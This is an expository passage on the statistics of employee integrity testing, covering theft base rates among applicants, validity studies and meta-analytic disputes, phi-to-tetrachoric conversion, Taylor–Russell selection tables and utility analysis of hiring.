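An employer who screens applicants needs the base rate among applicants, but most surveys cover people who already have jobs. The five studies of detected theft fit this need better because they followed people who took the test and were hired regardless of the result. However, these studies miss most of the theft. The anonymous surveys pick up a larger share of it, but in a different group.

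Applicants may well include a higher share of thieves than employees do. Clark and Hollinger warned that when firms quietly dismiss thieves, they pass them on to new employers, who never learn of the theft. They also found that young, recently hired employees reported stealing the most, and people like that apply for jobs more often. Suppose 20 of every 100 workers steal, and these 20 change jobs every year while the other 80 change jobs every four years. Each group produces 20 applicants a year, so half of all applicants steal, although only a fifth of workers do.

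A survey of college students by Hollinger (2012) provides weak evidence for this pattern. Students who had held more jobs were more likely to admit to theft at work, but having been drunk in public was a stronger predictor than the number of jobs. People who have had more jobs have also had more opportunities to steal, so the result does not show that they are less honest.

The workplace affects how much people steal. Employees at some retail firms in Clark and Hollinger's survey reported four times as much theft as those at others. The city seemed to matter less. Dallas–Fort Worth had almost twice Cleveland's rate of recorded larceny, but employee theft did not differ significantly between them. The best predictor of theft was how likely employees thought they were to get caught. An applicant might therefore steal at one firm and not at another, so the base rate for the same group of applicants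 can differ between firms.

### The hiring example at low and high base rates

The next table applies the earlier test to 1,000 applicants. The test correctly classifies 80 percent of dishonest applicants and 80 percent of honest ones. The table uses base rates from the studies above, rounded to whole percentages, and assumes they hold for applicants. It uses 50 percent for Wimbush and Dalton's "over 50".

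| What counts as dishonest | Base rate | Dishonest people flagged | Honest people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking store merchandise at least four times a year | 2% | 16 | 196 | 8% |
| Theft that the employer detects | 3% | 24 | 194 | 11% |
| Taking store merchandise at least once a year | 7% | 56 | 186 | 23% |
| Any of the seven retail acts | 35% | 280 | 130 | 68% |
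| Theft as Wimbush and Dalton estimated it | 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |

No real test would be equally accurate for all of these definitions, but holding accuracy constant in the table isolates the effect of the base rate. If half of applicants steal, four out of five flagged people are dishonest, so the complaint that most of them are honest is wrong. But a failing score is less informative than it seems, because it raises the chance that an applicant is dishonest only 1.6 times, from 50 to 80 percent, compared with nearly fourfold at a base rate of 3 percent. Passing is also less reassuring, since 100 of the 500 applicants who pass are dishonest, compared with 6 of the 782 who pass at a base rate of 3 percent.

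The Office of Technology Assessment reported that test publishers reply to critics that many of the supposedly honest people who fail may be thieves nobody has caught. If most of them are, theft must be widespread, and a failing score cannot single out a rare type of person. In Clark and Hollinger's figures, the most common acts are abusing discounts and taking supplies and materials. An employer who tolerates discount abuse but wants to avoid people who repeatedly take merchandise faces a base rate of about 2 percent, and 92 percent of the applicants flagged will not be such people.

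## How well integrity tests predict theft and misconduct

Employers gave 5,658 people an integrity test, hired them all regardless of score, and later caught 168 of them stealing. The Office of Technology Assessment could therefore compare the test results with what the employees did. Few studies allow this comparison, because an employer who hires only the people who pass never learns how the others would have behaved.

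### Five studies that followed everyone hired

The table gives the Office's counts for each study, where "caught" means whatever that study counted as detected theft. The last four columns follow from the counts if everyone who was not caught is treated as honest. Phi is the validity coefficient for two yes-or-no variables and has the same formula as *r*, given earlier.

| Study | People hired | Failed, caught | Failed, not caught | Passed, caught | Passed, not caught | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Phi |
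|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 479 | 16 | 222 | 1 | 240 | 94% | 52% | 6.7% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3,790 | 75 | 2,145 | 16 | 1,554 | 82% | 42% | 3.4% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 527 | 28 | 326 | 5 | 168 | 85% | 34% | 7.9% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 61 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 47 | 50% | 85% | 27.3% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 801 | 11 | 318 | 10 | 462 | 52% | 59% | 3.3% | 0.04 |
| **All** | 5,658 | 133 | 3,019 | 35 | 2,471 | 79% | 45% | 4.2% | 0.08 |

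In study 2, the largest, 2,220 of the 3,790 people hired had failed the test. The employer later dismissed 91 people for dishonesty, and 75 of them (82 percent) had failed. But so had 2,145 people whom the employer never caught being dishonest. They made up 58 percent of everyone with a clean record and 97 percent of everyone who failed.

A failing score was still somewhat informative. The employer caught 3.4 percent of those who failed and 1.0 percent of those who passed. The test flagged 75 of the 91 thieves, whereas failing 59 percent of people at random would have flagged about 53. However, the likelihood ratio was only 0.82 / 0.58, or 1.4, compared with 4 for the test in the earlier hiring example. The real test failed about the same share of dishonest people as the invented one, but nearly three times as large a share of honest people.

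Across the five studies, employers did not catch 73 to 97 percent of the people who failed, or 94 to 99.6 percent of those who passed. The Office's misapplied "94 percent" comes from the second range, which looks impressive mainly because employers catch so few people. Over all five studies, employers did not catch 98.6 percent of those who passed, compared with 97.0 percent of everyone hired.

The results vary a good deal, and some depend on very few people. Study 4 has the best positive predictive value and the highest phi, but it followed only 61 people, six of whom were caught stealing. The test flagged three of those six. If it had flagged two, its sensitivity would have dropped from 50 to 33 percent. A test with no predictive value that failed 11 of the 61 people would flag at least three of the six thieves about one time in fifteen. In study 5, the test flagged 11 of 21 thieves, when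 chance would have produced eight or nine.

All five studies came from the publishers of the tests. The Office noted that without independent studies nobody could dispel the suspicion that publishers report only their successes, though it did not take the publishers' role as proof of bad research. The publishers also chose the cutoffs for research purposes, and employers may use different ones.

The Office pointed out that undetected theft could make the tests look either better or worse than they are. Suppose the employer in study 2 caught only one thief in five, making the true total 455. If the uncaught thieves failed the test as often as the caught ones did, 375 of the 2,220 people who failed were thieves. The positive predictive value would then be 17 percent instead of 3.4, and phi would be 0.18 instead of 0.08. But people who are good at hiding theft may also be good at giving the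 right answers on a test. If half of the 364 uncaught thieves passed, the test flagged only 257 of the 455 thieves, or 56 percent. Since 59 percent of all hires failed, the test would have been worthless. Managers who know the scores could also distort the results by keeping a closer watch on people who failed and so catching more of them.

### Misconduct other than theft

Because theft is hard to detect, publishers also began to test their products against more common kinds of misconduct. In a hotel study that the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed, 169 applicants took a test and were hired regardless of the result. Of the 53 who failed, 37 had lost their jobs by the end of the study, compared with 49 of the 116 who passed. The positive predictive value was therefore 70 percent, and phi was 0.26.

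These figures look far better than those from the theft studies, partly because the outcome was common. Half of the people hired lost their jobs, so even choosing people at random would have had a positive predictive value of about 50 percent. The test flagged only 43 percent of those who lost their jobs. The reasons for the terminations were unclear, so some of the correct predictions probably had nothing to do with dishonesty.

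In three other studies, the tests missed between 17 and 29 percent of the people whose employers later judged them counterproductive. Two of these studies also reported false-positive rates of 22 and 29 percent. Any combination of these miss rates and false-positive rates gives a likelihood ratio between 2.4 and 3.8, higher than in any of the four larger theft studies. The tests may predict general misconduct better than theft, or misconduct may be easier to record accurately than theft.

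Some researchers compared a whole firm's losses before and after it introduced a test. Almost all reported improvements, but most had no proper control group, so a change of management or season could have produced the same result. In one study, the largest fall in missing stock came in the first two months after the firm switched from the polygraph to an integrity test. Most of the staff in those months would have been hired before the switch, so better selection can hardly explain the fall. The one study with two control groups found no statistically significant difference between the stores.

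### Pooled correlations

Most studies of integrity tests report only a correlation, and a meta-analysis combines these results statistically. The largest is *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), published in a journal as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993). It covers 665 validity coefficients and more than 576,000 data points. The average correlation with all kinds of counterproductive behaviour was 0.47, but this average combines very different studies. The table breaks down the results for overt tests.

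| Outcome | When measured | Applicants | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, from records or other people | Later | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Broad misconduct, from records or other people | Later | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Broad misconduct, from records or other people | Same time as the test | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Theft, admitted by the test-taker | Same time as the test | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Broad misconduct, admitted by the test-taker | Same time as the test | 0.46 | 0.99 |

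An employer screening applicants needs to know how well a test predicts their later behavior, so the relevant figures for overt tests are 0.13 for theft and 0.39 for broad misconduct. For personality-based tests, the figure for broad misconduct was 0.29, and there were no studies of theft alone. Because overt tests predicted broad misconduct better than theft, Ones and colleagues suspected that these tests measure general conscientiousness rather than a specific tendency to steal.

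The figures for admissions are much higher but are weak evidence about conduct. Someone who admits to misconduct on a questionnaire will probably give similar answers on an integrity test taken at the same time, so the correlation is between two self-descriptions. A correlation of 0.99 suggests the two measure almost the same thing. Other figures in the table are puzzling. Ones and colleagues had no explanation for the 0.09 among employees followed over time, and the 0.32 for applicants comes from only two studies with 213 people in total.

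All the correlations in the table include upward corrections for two problems. Records and ratings of misconduct contain errors, which weaken any correlation with them. Correlations are also weakened by range restriction, which occurs when the people in a study have more similar scores than applicants in general, for example because the employer has already rejected the low scorers. With the average values that Ones and colleagues used, the two corrections would raise an observed correlation of 0.09 to about 0.13. They had no direct figure for the reliability of theft records, so they used one for misconduct in general. If the reliability of theft records is 0.30 instead of 0.69, the estimate for theft would rise from 0.13 to 0.20.

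### The dispute over publishers' data

The second large meta-analysis reached lower figures. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, used stricter rules for including studies and kept 104 of them, about half by test publishers and half by others. For counterproductive behaviour, the average correlation was 0.26 before correction for errors in the outcome measure and 0.32 after it. The corrected figure depended heavily on the source of the outcome:

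| Source of information on misconduct | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The test-taker's own report | 0.42 |
| Employee records | 0.15 |
| Reports by other people | 0.11 |

The corrected correlation with job performance was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others. Ones and colleagues had estimated 0.41 for supervisors' ratings of performance. In their data, published and unpublished sources gave nearly the same results, but this does not rule out a difference between test publishers' studies and other studies, since test publishers' researchers can also publish in journals.

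Both the test publishers and the earlier team objected. *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012) argued that the new results confirmed a meaningful link between the tests and misconduct, and attributed the cautious conclusions to the study's limited scope. *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 2012) argued that the new database was incomplete and included scales that were not integrity tests. It also criticised Van Iddekinge and colleagues for examining influences such as study design and type of outcome one at a time. If publishers' studies differ from others in several such ways, those differences, rather than bias, may explain the gap between 0.27 and 0.12.

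Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, replied that only about 30 percent of the earlier team's studies they could obtain met their standards. Some types of study they excluded gave suspiciously high results. Studies comparing integrity tests with polygraph results, for example, produced corrected correlations as high as 0.80. Those correlations measure agreement with another doubtful test, so they are weak evidence that integrity tests predict theft.

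Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, compared the two analyses on the studies that matter most to employers, which followed applicants over time and did not rely on self-reports. They thought it unlikely that the disagreement came from the rules for excluding studies, the statistical corrections, or chance differences in which studies each team had. They could not identify the cause because neither team had fully documented the individual results that went into its averages.

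The disagreement is mostly about broad misconduct, where estimates for outcomes that do not depend on self-report range from about 0.1 to 0.4. Nobody has established which end is closer to the truth. For detected theft, the second analysis's main results include no estimate to compare with the figure of 0.13, but that figure is low enough that sceptics have little reason to dispute it.

### Later work on corrections and faking

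More recent research gives reasons to favour the lower figures. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that psychologists had routinely corrected too much for range restriction, the narrower spread of test scores among people hired than among all applicants. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread among those hired is only 60 percent of the spread among applicants, so the correction divides the observed correlation by 0.60, raising it by 67 percent. But in many validity studies the employer chose people by some other method, such as an interview, and tested them afterwards. Unless the two methods agree closely or the employer hires very few applicants, the spread among those hired stays above 90 percent of the spread among applicants, and the proper correction is under about 10 percent.

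Researchers had often taken large corrections from studies of the first kind and applied them to all their studies. Removing the excess correction lowered most estimated correlations with job performance by 0.10 to 0.20. This revision did not estimate correlations with theft, but the same reasoning applies to them. Ones and colleagues used a single set of range-restriction values for all their studies, with an average ratio of 0.81. In the five theft studies, however, employers hired everyone regardless of score, so the test had not narrowed the range. Without the correction, Ones and colleagues' correlation of 0.13 for theft would be about 0.11, and their 0.39 for broad misconduct would be about 0.32.

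Faking is another reason for caution, since applicants have more to gain from a good score than employees who take a test for research. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality test validity differs between low-stakes and high-stakes employment settings*, examined personality tests in general rather than integrity tests. The average correlation was 0.17 in low-stakes settings and 0.13 in high-stakes ones, but a comparison of matched studies found 0.27 and 0.12. Loy and colleagues advised employers to treat results from low-stakes settings as provisional.

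Results for integrity tests are inconsistent. In studies that followed people over time, Ones and colleagues found that scores correlated more strongly with supervisors' ratings for applicants (0.41) than for employees (0.26), and they inferred that faking does not destroy the tests' validity. In *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) concluded that faking lowers the validity of personality tests but leaves them with some useful predictive power.

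### Why correlations with rare outcomes are small

In study 2, phi was only 0.08, yet the employer caught people who had failed more than three times as often as people who had passed. A correlation can be this low for a test of some use because it depends on the base rate as well as on the test. With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false-positive rate, *b* for the base rate and *q* for the share of people who fail, the formula for phi can be rewritten as

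*r* = (*s* − *f*) × √[*b* (1 − *b*)] / √[*q* (1 − *q*)].

The term *s* − *f* measures how well the test separates dishonest from honest people. It does not change with the base rate, but √[*b* (1 − *b*)] does, falling from 0.5 when half of the people are dishonest to 0.15 at study 2's base rate of 2.4 percent. Even if the test in study 2 had failed all 91 thieves, with the total number of people failed still at 2,220, phi would have been only 0.13.

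The middle column of the next table gives phi for the 80 percent accurate test from the earlier hiring example. The last column concerns a conversion explained below.

| Base rate | Phi for the 80 percent test | Conversion factor for a correlation with full scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 1.43 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 2.11 |
| 3% | 0.25 | 2.51 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 3.73 |

Taylor and Russell's model of hiring avoids this dependence by assuming that both the test score and the outcome lie on continuous, bell-shaped scales. For theft, the outcome scale is a person's tendency to get caught stealing, and everyone above some threshold is caught. The model uses the correlation between the two scales, written ρ (rho). Researchers who have only a yes-or-no outcome must convert their correlation before using it in the model.

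If the study used full test scores, the conversion has a formula. Let *h* be the height of the standard bell curve at the threshold, and let higher scores mean more dishonest answers. The derivation takes three steps:

1. In the model, the average score of those caught is ρ*h* / *b* standard deviations above the overall average, and the average score of everyone else is ρ*h* / (1 − *b*) below it. The gap between the two groups is therefore ρ*h* / [*b* (1 − *b*)].
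2. The correlation between a full score and a yes-or-no outcome equals this gap multiplied by √[*b* (1 − *b*)]. Hence *r* = ρ*h* / √[*b* (1 − *b*)].
3. Solving for ρ gives ρ = *r* × √[*b* (1 − *b*)] / *h*.

At a base rate of 3 percent, *h* is 0.068 and √[*b* (1 − *b*)] is 0.171, so the conversion factor is 2.5. An observed correlation of 0.10 with theft then corresponds to a ρ of 0.25.

If a study recorded only a pass or a fail, as the five theft studies did, the factor in the table is not enough, because dividing the scores into two groups also lowers the correlation. The researcher needs the tetrachoric correlation, which a computer finds by trial and error. In study 2, 58.6 percent of hires failed and the employer caught 2.4 percent of all hires. If the two scales were unrelated, 1.4 percent of all hires would have both failed and been caught (0.586 × 0.024). The actual share was 2.0 percent,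 which the model produces when ρ is 0.29.

| Study | Phi | Converted correlation (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| **All** | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The two highest values are the least reliable, since only six people were caught in study 4 and only one known thief in study 1 had passed the test. The conversion is also affected by undetected theft, and it assumes that a tendency nobody can observe follows a bell curve.

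Converting study 2's phi of 0.08 to a ρ of 0.29 does not make the test more accurate. The employer still had no evidence of theft against 97 percent of those who failed. The conversion matters because users of Taylor and Russell's tables enter the base rate separately. If they enter phi as the correlation, they count the rarity of theft twice and the test seems weaker than it is.

It is also a mistake to convert a correlation that has already been converted. Ones and colleagues calculated phi themselves for 122 of their coefficients and then corrected it for the split into two groups, so their 0.13 for theft may already be partly converted. If none of it were, and the base rate were 3 percent, conversion would raise it to about 0.33. The correlation to use in the Taylor–Russell model for detected theft therefore probably lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Measures of broad misconduct are often ratings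 or counts, such as days absent, which need little or no conversion.

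## Taylor–Russell tables: how much a test improves the group hired

In the 1930s, psychologists commonly judged a hiring test by how closely its scores predicted each person's later work. By that standard, even a fairly good test looked almost useless. Taylor and Russell proposed judging a test by the share of people hired who turn out satisfactory when an employer picks the best scorers. When "satisfactory" means "honest", their model shows how many dishonest people a weak integrity test keeps out of a workforce.

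### The pessimism about small correlations

The usual yardstick was a measure of efficiency associated with the psychologist Clark Hull:

*E* = 1 − √(1 − *r*²).

If a test's validity coefficient is r, the typical error in predicting one person's outcome from the test is √(1 − r²) times the error without it. A coefficient of 0.50 leaves 87 percent of the error, so the test is only 13 percent efficient. At 0.20, it is 2 percent efficient. The coefficient has to reach 0.87 before the test removes half the error that a perfect test would.

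Validity coefficients in employment offices and schools usually ranged from 0.20 to 0.50, so by this measure most tests were between 2 and 13 percent efficient. Taylor and Russell thought the resulting pessimism about tests was unwarranted for employers with more applicants than jobs.

### The model

On a scatter plot of the model's two bell-shaped scales, with test scores along the bottom and job outcomes up the side, applicants form an oval cloud that is narrower the higher the correlation ρ. Two straight lines divide the cloud:

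1. A horizontal line separates satisfactory workers from unsatisfactory ones. Its height depends on the share of present employees whom the firm considers satisfactory.
2. A vertical line separates the applicants the employer hires from those it rejects. Its position depends on the selection ratio.

The lines create four areas. Area *A* holds the satisfactory people hired, *B* the unsatisfactory people hired, *C* the unsatisfactory people rejected and *D* the satisfactory people rejected. The success ratio is *A* / (*A* + *B*).

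In Taylor and Russell's main example, half of the present employees are satisfactory, the validity is 0.50 and the employer hires the best 30 percent of applicants. The model then gives these counts for 1,000 applicants:

| | Hired | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satisfactory** | 222 (*A*) | 278 (*D*) | 500 |
| **Unsatisfactory** | 78 (*B*) | 422 (*C*) | 500 |
| **Total** | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

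The success ratio is 222 / 300, or 74 percent. A worthless test would give 50 percent and a perfect one 100 percent, so this test adds 24 of the 50 percentage points that a perfect test would add. That is nearly half, although its "efficiency" is 13 percent. With a validity of only 0.20, the success ratio would be 59 percent.

A lower selection ratio also raises the share of satisfactory hires, while a firm that has to hire every applicant gains nothing from any test. If the employer in the example can hire only the top-scoring tenth of applicants, 84 percent of hires will be satisfactory. With a test validity of 0.50, a firm that hires 20 percent of its applicants gets 78 percent satisfactory hires, slightly more than the 77 percent that a firm hiring 65 percent would get with a perfect test.

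To calculate the areas, let *x* be an applicant's score, in standard deviations above the average. The outcomes of people with that score follow a bell curve centred on ρ*x*, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). If *y*ₛ is the line for satisfactory work, the chance that such a person is satisfactory is

*p*(*x*) = Φ[(ρ*x* − *y*ₛ) / √(1 − ρ²)],

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The success ratio is the average of *p*(*x*) over everyone the employer hires. If *x*ₕ is the hiring line and φ the height of the bell curve, then

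success ratio = ∫ φ(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x* / ∫ φ(*x*) d*x*, with both integrals running from *x*ₕ upwards.

Taylor and Russell calculated success ratios from existing tables of the bivariate bell curve and published them in eleven tables, one for each share of satisfactory employees from 5 to 95 percent. Software now does the integration directly. Waller's program can also solve for an input, such as the validity an employer would need to reach a chosen success ratio.

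### Fifty dishonest applicants among 1,000

For an integrity test, the horizontal line separates honest from dishonest people. In this example, 50 of 1,000 applicants are dishonest, and the employer hires the half who score better on a test with a validity of 0.20. That validity is the middle of the range that the evidence supports for detected theft. Sackett also uses two applicants for each opening in an example about supermarket cashiers.

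With a correlation this low, the chance that an applicant is dishonest changes slowly with the score. It is 3.0 percent for someone one standard deviation above the average and 7.0 percent for someone one standard deviation below. Even at two standard deviations below, where only about one applicant in 40 scores that low, the chance is 10 percent.

These small differences add up over 500 hires. An employer would hire 25 dishonest people by lottery and about 17 by using the test. The next table gives the result for this cutoff and two others.

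| | Reject the lowest 10% | Reject the lower half | Hire only the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hired | 900 | 500 | 100 |
| Dishonest people hired | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| Dishonest share of hires | 4.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Dishonest people rejected | 9 | 33 | 48 |
| Honest people rejected | 91 | 467 | 852 |
| Honest share of those rejected | 91% | 93% | 95% |

When the employer rejects half the applicants, the dishonest share of hires falls from 5 percent to about 3.4 percent. In Taylor and Russell's terms, the success ratio rises from 95 to 96.6 percent, a gain of less than two points. The same change cuts the number of dishonest hires by about a third, from the 25 expected under a lottery to 17. The gain looks smaller in the success ratio because the difference of eight people is divided by everyone hired, not just by those 25.

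About 93 percent of the 500 people rejected are honest, slightly less than the 95 percent among people rejected by lottery. The likelihood ratio of a failing score is only 1.35, close to the 1.4 in the largest of the five theft studies.

Rejecting only the lowest-scoring 10 percent of applicants improves the workforce much less. About 9 of the 100 people rejected are dishonest, compared with 5 if they were chosen at random, and the dishonest share of hires falls only to 4.5 percent. But each rejection is more likely to be correct, because the lowest scorers are almost twice as likely to be dishonest as applicants in general. A stricter cutoff rejects more dishonest people, but also many more honest people for each dishonest one, because it includes more applicants with middling scores, among whom the two groups are harder to tell apart.

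The printed tables round to whole percentages, which obscures most of this. When half the applicants are hired, the tables show the share of honest hires rising from 95 to 97 percent. At the 10 percent cutoff, they show 95 percent both before and after, so the test appears to have no effect.

A shop that hires 20 people might notice the difference, but not reliably. The chance that all 20 were honest would be 36 percent if the shop chose them at random and 50 percent if it hired them from the better-scoring half of applicants.

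The firm would need a test with a validity of about 0.31 to halve the dishonest share of its hires, from 5 to 2.5 percent, if it still hired half of its applicants. Cutting the share to 1 percent would take a validity of about 0.54, far above any credible estimate for predicting theft.

### Why the gain is largest near one half

For a weak test, a short formula comes close to the exact gain in the success ratio:

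gain ≈ ρ × *h*ₛ × *h*ₕ / (selection ratio),

where *h*ₛ and *h*ₕ are the heights of the bell curve at the line for satisfactory work and at the hiring line. Everything except *h*ₛ describes how far the test raises the average outcome of the people hired. With a validity of 0.20 and half of the applicants hired, the average rises by 0.16 of a standard deviation, however common dishonesty is.

A small upward shift raises the success ratio only by moving people across the line from unsatisfactory to satisfactory. A bell curve has more people near its middle than in its tails. If half of the applicants are satisfactory, the line runs through the middle, where the curve's height is 0.40. If 95 percent are satisfactory, it runs through the lower tail, where the height is 0.10. The same test therefore raises the success ratio about four times as much in the first case, by 6.4 percentage points compared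 with 1.6.

The next table keeps the validity at 0.20 and the selection ratio at one half.

| Dishonest share of applicants | Dishonest share of hires | Fall in percentage points | Fall relative to a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43.6% | 6.4 | 13% |
| 30% | 24.4% | 5.6 | 19% |
| 20% | 15.5% | 4.5 | 22% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 2.8 | 28% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 1.6 | 33% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.4 | 41% |

The base rate also limits how much any test can help. When 95 percent of applicants are already honest, even a perfect test can raise the percentage of honest hires by only 5 points, so a gain of 1.6 points is about a third of the maximum. When half are honest, a perfect test could add 50 points, and the gain of 6.4 points is only 13 percent of that. As dishonesty becomes rarer, the test adds fewer points but removes a larger proportion of the dishonest hires.

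A shortage of good applicants also limits the gain. If only 5 percent of applicants were satisfactory and the firm had to hire half, even a perfect test could raise the satisfactory share of hires only to 10 percent, because there would be no more good people to find. With a better test and stricter selection, the gain peaks when fewer than half of applicants are satisfactory. At a validity of 0.50, with only the top-scoring 5 percent hired, the largest gain in Taylor and Russell's tables is 42 points, from 30 to 72 percent satisfactory.

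### Guastello and Rieke's estimate of one point

Guastello and Rieke (1991), in *A review and critique of honesty test research*, applied the Taylor–Russell approach to the three most commonly used honesty tests. They estimated a gain of about 1 percent over the base rate of success and seriously questioned whether employers should keep using such tests to screen applicants.

Their estimate starts from a lower validity than the one in the example above. After corrections, the average correlation with objective measures of theft was 0.08, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.14. A correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in theft. But a gain in points also depends on the selection ratio and on how many workers count as satisfactory, so the one point is not a fixed property of the tests. If the firm hires half of its applicants, a validity of 0.08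 gives these gains:

- 0.7 points when 5 percent of applicants are dishonest
- 1.1 points when 10 percent are
- 2.5 points when half are.

In the first case, the confidence interval for the correlation allows a gain of anything from 0.2 to 1.1 points.

The 0.08 may also need converting before it goes into the model. If it is an unconverted correlation between full scores and a yes-or-no record of theft, and the employers caught 3 percent of staff, the matching ρ would be about 0.20. With half of the applicants hired, the gain would then be 1.1 points instead of 0.4. That is again "about one point", but it would cut the share of hires caught stealing by more than a third, from 3 percent to 1.9. Guastello and Rieke's figure is therefore compatible both with a test that does very little and with one that prevents a good part of detected theft.

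They also reported a false-positive rate of 0.44 when they counted only nontrivial thefts. If this is the share of honest people who fail, it is close to the 49 percent in the half-hired example.

### Where real hiring departs from the model

The tables assume bell curves, and the software guide *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* advises users to try other shapes when their data are skewed. The five theft studies cannot show whether the assumption holds, because any two-by-two table of passes, failures and thefts fits the bell curves exactly at some value of ρ. To test the assumption, an employer would need to count thieves at several score levels, and few firms catch enough thieves to do so.

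In the example, the assumed shape makes little difference. Suppose dishonest people are a separate type whose scores follow their own bell curve, with an average 0.43 standard deviations below that of honest people, as the model implies. The better-scoring half then still contains 17 of them, and the lowest tenth contains 9.6 instead of 9.4. The assumption would matter more for a test that draws most of its information from a few damaging admissions. Rejecting the few applicants who made them would achieve nearly everything the test can do, so a stricter cutoff would add little.

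Taylor and Russell also assumed that applicants resemble present employees, so a firm can use the share of satisfactory workers on its staff to estimate the share among applicants. If thieves change jobs more often than other people, this estimate is too high.

A larger error can come from the way an employer uses the scores. The model applies only if the firm hires everyone above a cutoff score and nobody below it. Many firms use an integrity test only to remove the worst scorers, then choose among the rest by other means. Suppose the firm with 500 jobs rejects the lowest 10 percent and fills the posts from the remaining 900 by an interview that has no bearing on honesty. It will hire about 23 dishonest people, compared with 17 if it had hired the top 500 scorers. A manager who looked up a selection ratio of one half would expect a gain of 1.6 points and get 0.5. The correct selection ratio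 is the share of applicants who pass the test, which here is 90 percent.

Most employers want more than honesty. Sackett calls the opportunity to be selective a scarce resource, since a supermarket with two applicants per post could use it to select for speed or customer service, or to avoid misconduct. If the firm gives equal weight to honesty and to an unrelated test of speed, and must hire half its applicants, each test can fail only 29 percent of them. The dishonest share of hires is then 3.9 percent instead of 3.4. When the two tests are positively correlated, the same people tend to fail both, so each cutoff can be a little stricter.

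Some of the people chosen also turn the job down, and the employer then has to go further down the list. Colarelli, Roscoe and colleagues (2011), in *Administrative Assumptions in Top-Down Selection*, list acceptance by top applicants among the conditions top-down hiring needs to work. Murphy (1986), in *When Your Top Choice Turns You Down*, calculated that under realistic conditions the usual formulas overstate the productivity gains from testing by 30 to 80 percent, and that this happens even when an employer uses the test only for screening.

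Refusals have an effect of similar size in the honesty example. If one applicant in four declines at random, the firm must make 667 offers to fill 500 posts. The dishonest share of hires is then 3.8 percent, and ignoring refusals overstates the gain by about 36 percent. The error is larger if the highest scorers are the most likely to have other offers, a case Murphy also worked out.

Finally, the model sorts workers into only two groups, honest and dishonest. A cashier who takes one item a year and one who empties the till every month both count as one dishonest hire, and all honest workers count as equally good. The result also depends on where the firm draws the line between the groups. In Clark and Hollinger's survey of retail employees, 7 percent had taken merchandise at least once in the past year and 2 percent at least four times. With a validity of 0.20 and half of the applicants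 hired, the test raises the success ratio by 2.1 percentage points under the first definition and 0.8 under the second, for the same applicants with the same scores. The 0.8-point gain may be worth more to the shop, because people who steal repeatedly probably take more, but the success ratio doesn't reflect how much each dishonest hire costs.

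## Utility analysis: the costs and gains of rejecting applicants

Utility analysis puts a money value on better hiring, so an employer can compare the gain with the cost of testing. The usual formula treats performance as a matter of degree, which suits a job such as programming. Theft needs a different calculation, because most employees steal little or nothing and a few steal a great deal.

### The Brogden–Cronbach–Gleser formula

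Brogden published the original formula in 1949, and Cronbach and Gleser added the cost of testing in 1965. Cabrera and Raju, in *Utility Analysis*, describe it as the basis of most later work. With a term for the number of years people stay, it is

gain = *n* × *t* × *r* × SDy × *z* − *c*.

- *n* is the number of people hired.
- *t* is the average number of years they stay.
- *r* is the validity coefficient, with job performance as the criterion.
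- SDy is the money value of one standard deviation of performance. It is roughly the difference in yearly worth between an average worker and one who does better than 85 percent of colleagues.
- *z* is the average test score of those hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant. If the employer hires from the top down, it is 0.80 when half of the applicants get jobs and 1.40 when a fifth do.
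- *c* is the cost of testing all the applicants, including those who fail.

personnelSelectionUtility's *Continuous and monetary utility*, a guide to a statistical software package, gives an example. A firm hires the best fifth of its applicants, 100 people, who stay for three years. The test has a validity of 0.35, SDy is $50,000 and testing costs $75,000. The average hire performs 0.35 × 1.40 = 0.49 standard deviations better than a randomly chosen applicant, which is worth about $24,500 a year. Over 100 people and three years that comes to $7.35 million, or $7.27 million after the cost of testing.

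The cost of testing is only 1 percent of the gross gain, so almost any test with some validity will appear worth its cost. The result depends far more on SDy, which is also the hardest term to measure. In one of Cabrera and Raju's comparisons, a test with a validity of 0.25 gains $7,243 per hire where SDy is $30,000, while a test with a validity of 0.65 gains only $3,139 where SDy is $5,000.

### Estimating the value of performance

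Employers seldom know what each worker's output is worth, and for decades this kept the formula out of use. In 1979, Schmidt, Hunter, McKenzie and Muldrow proposed asking supervisors to estimate the yearly value of an employee at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of performance. Supervisors could imagine what an outside firm would charge for the same work if that helped. On a bell curve, the 15th and 85th percentiles each lie about one standard deviation from the middle, so averaging the differences in value between the 15th and 50th percentiles and between the 50th and 85th gives SDy.

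Schmidt and colleagues applied the method to computer programmers in the US federal government. According to Hunter (1984), they found that if the government hired half of all applicants, it could save $376 million over ten years by choosing programmers with a cognitive ability test instead of at random.

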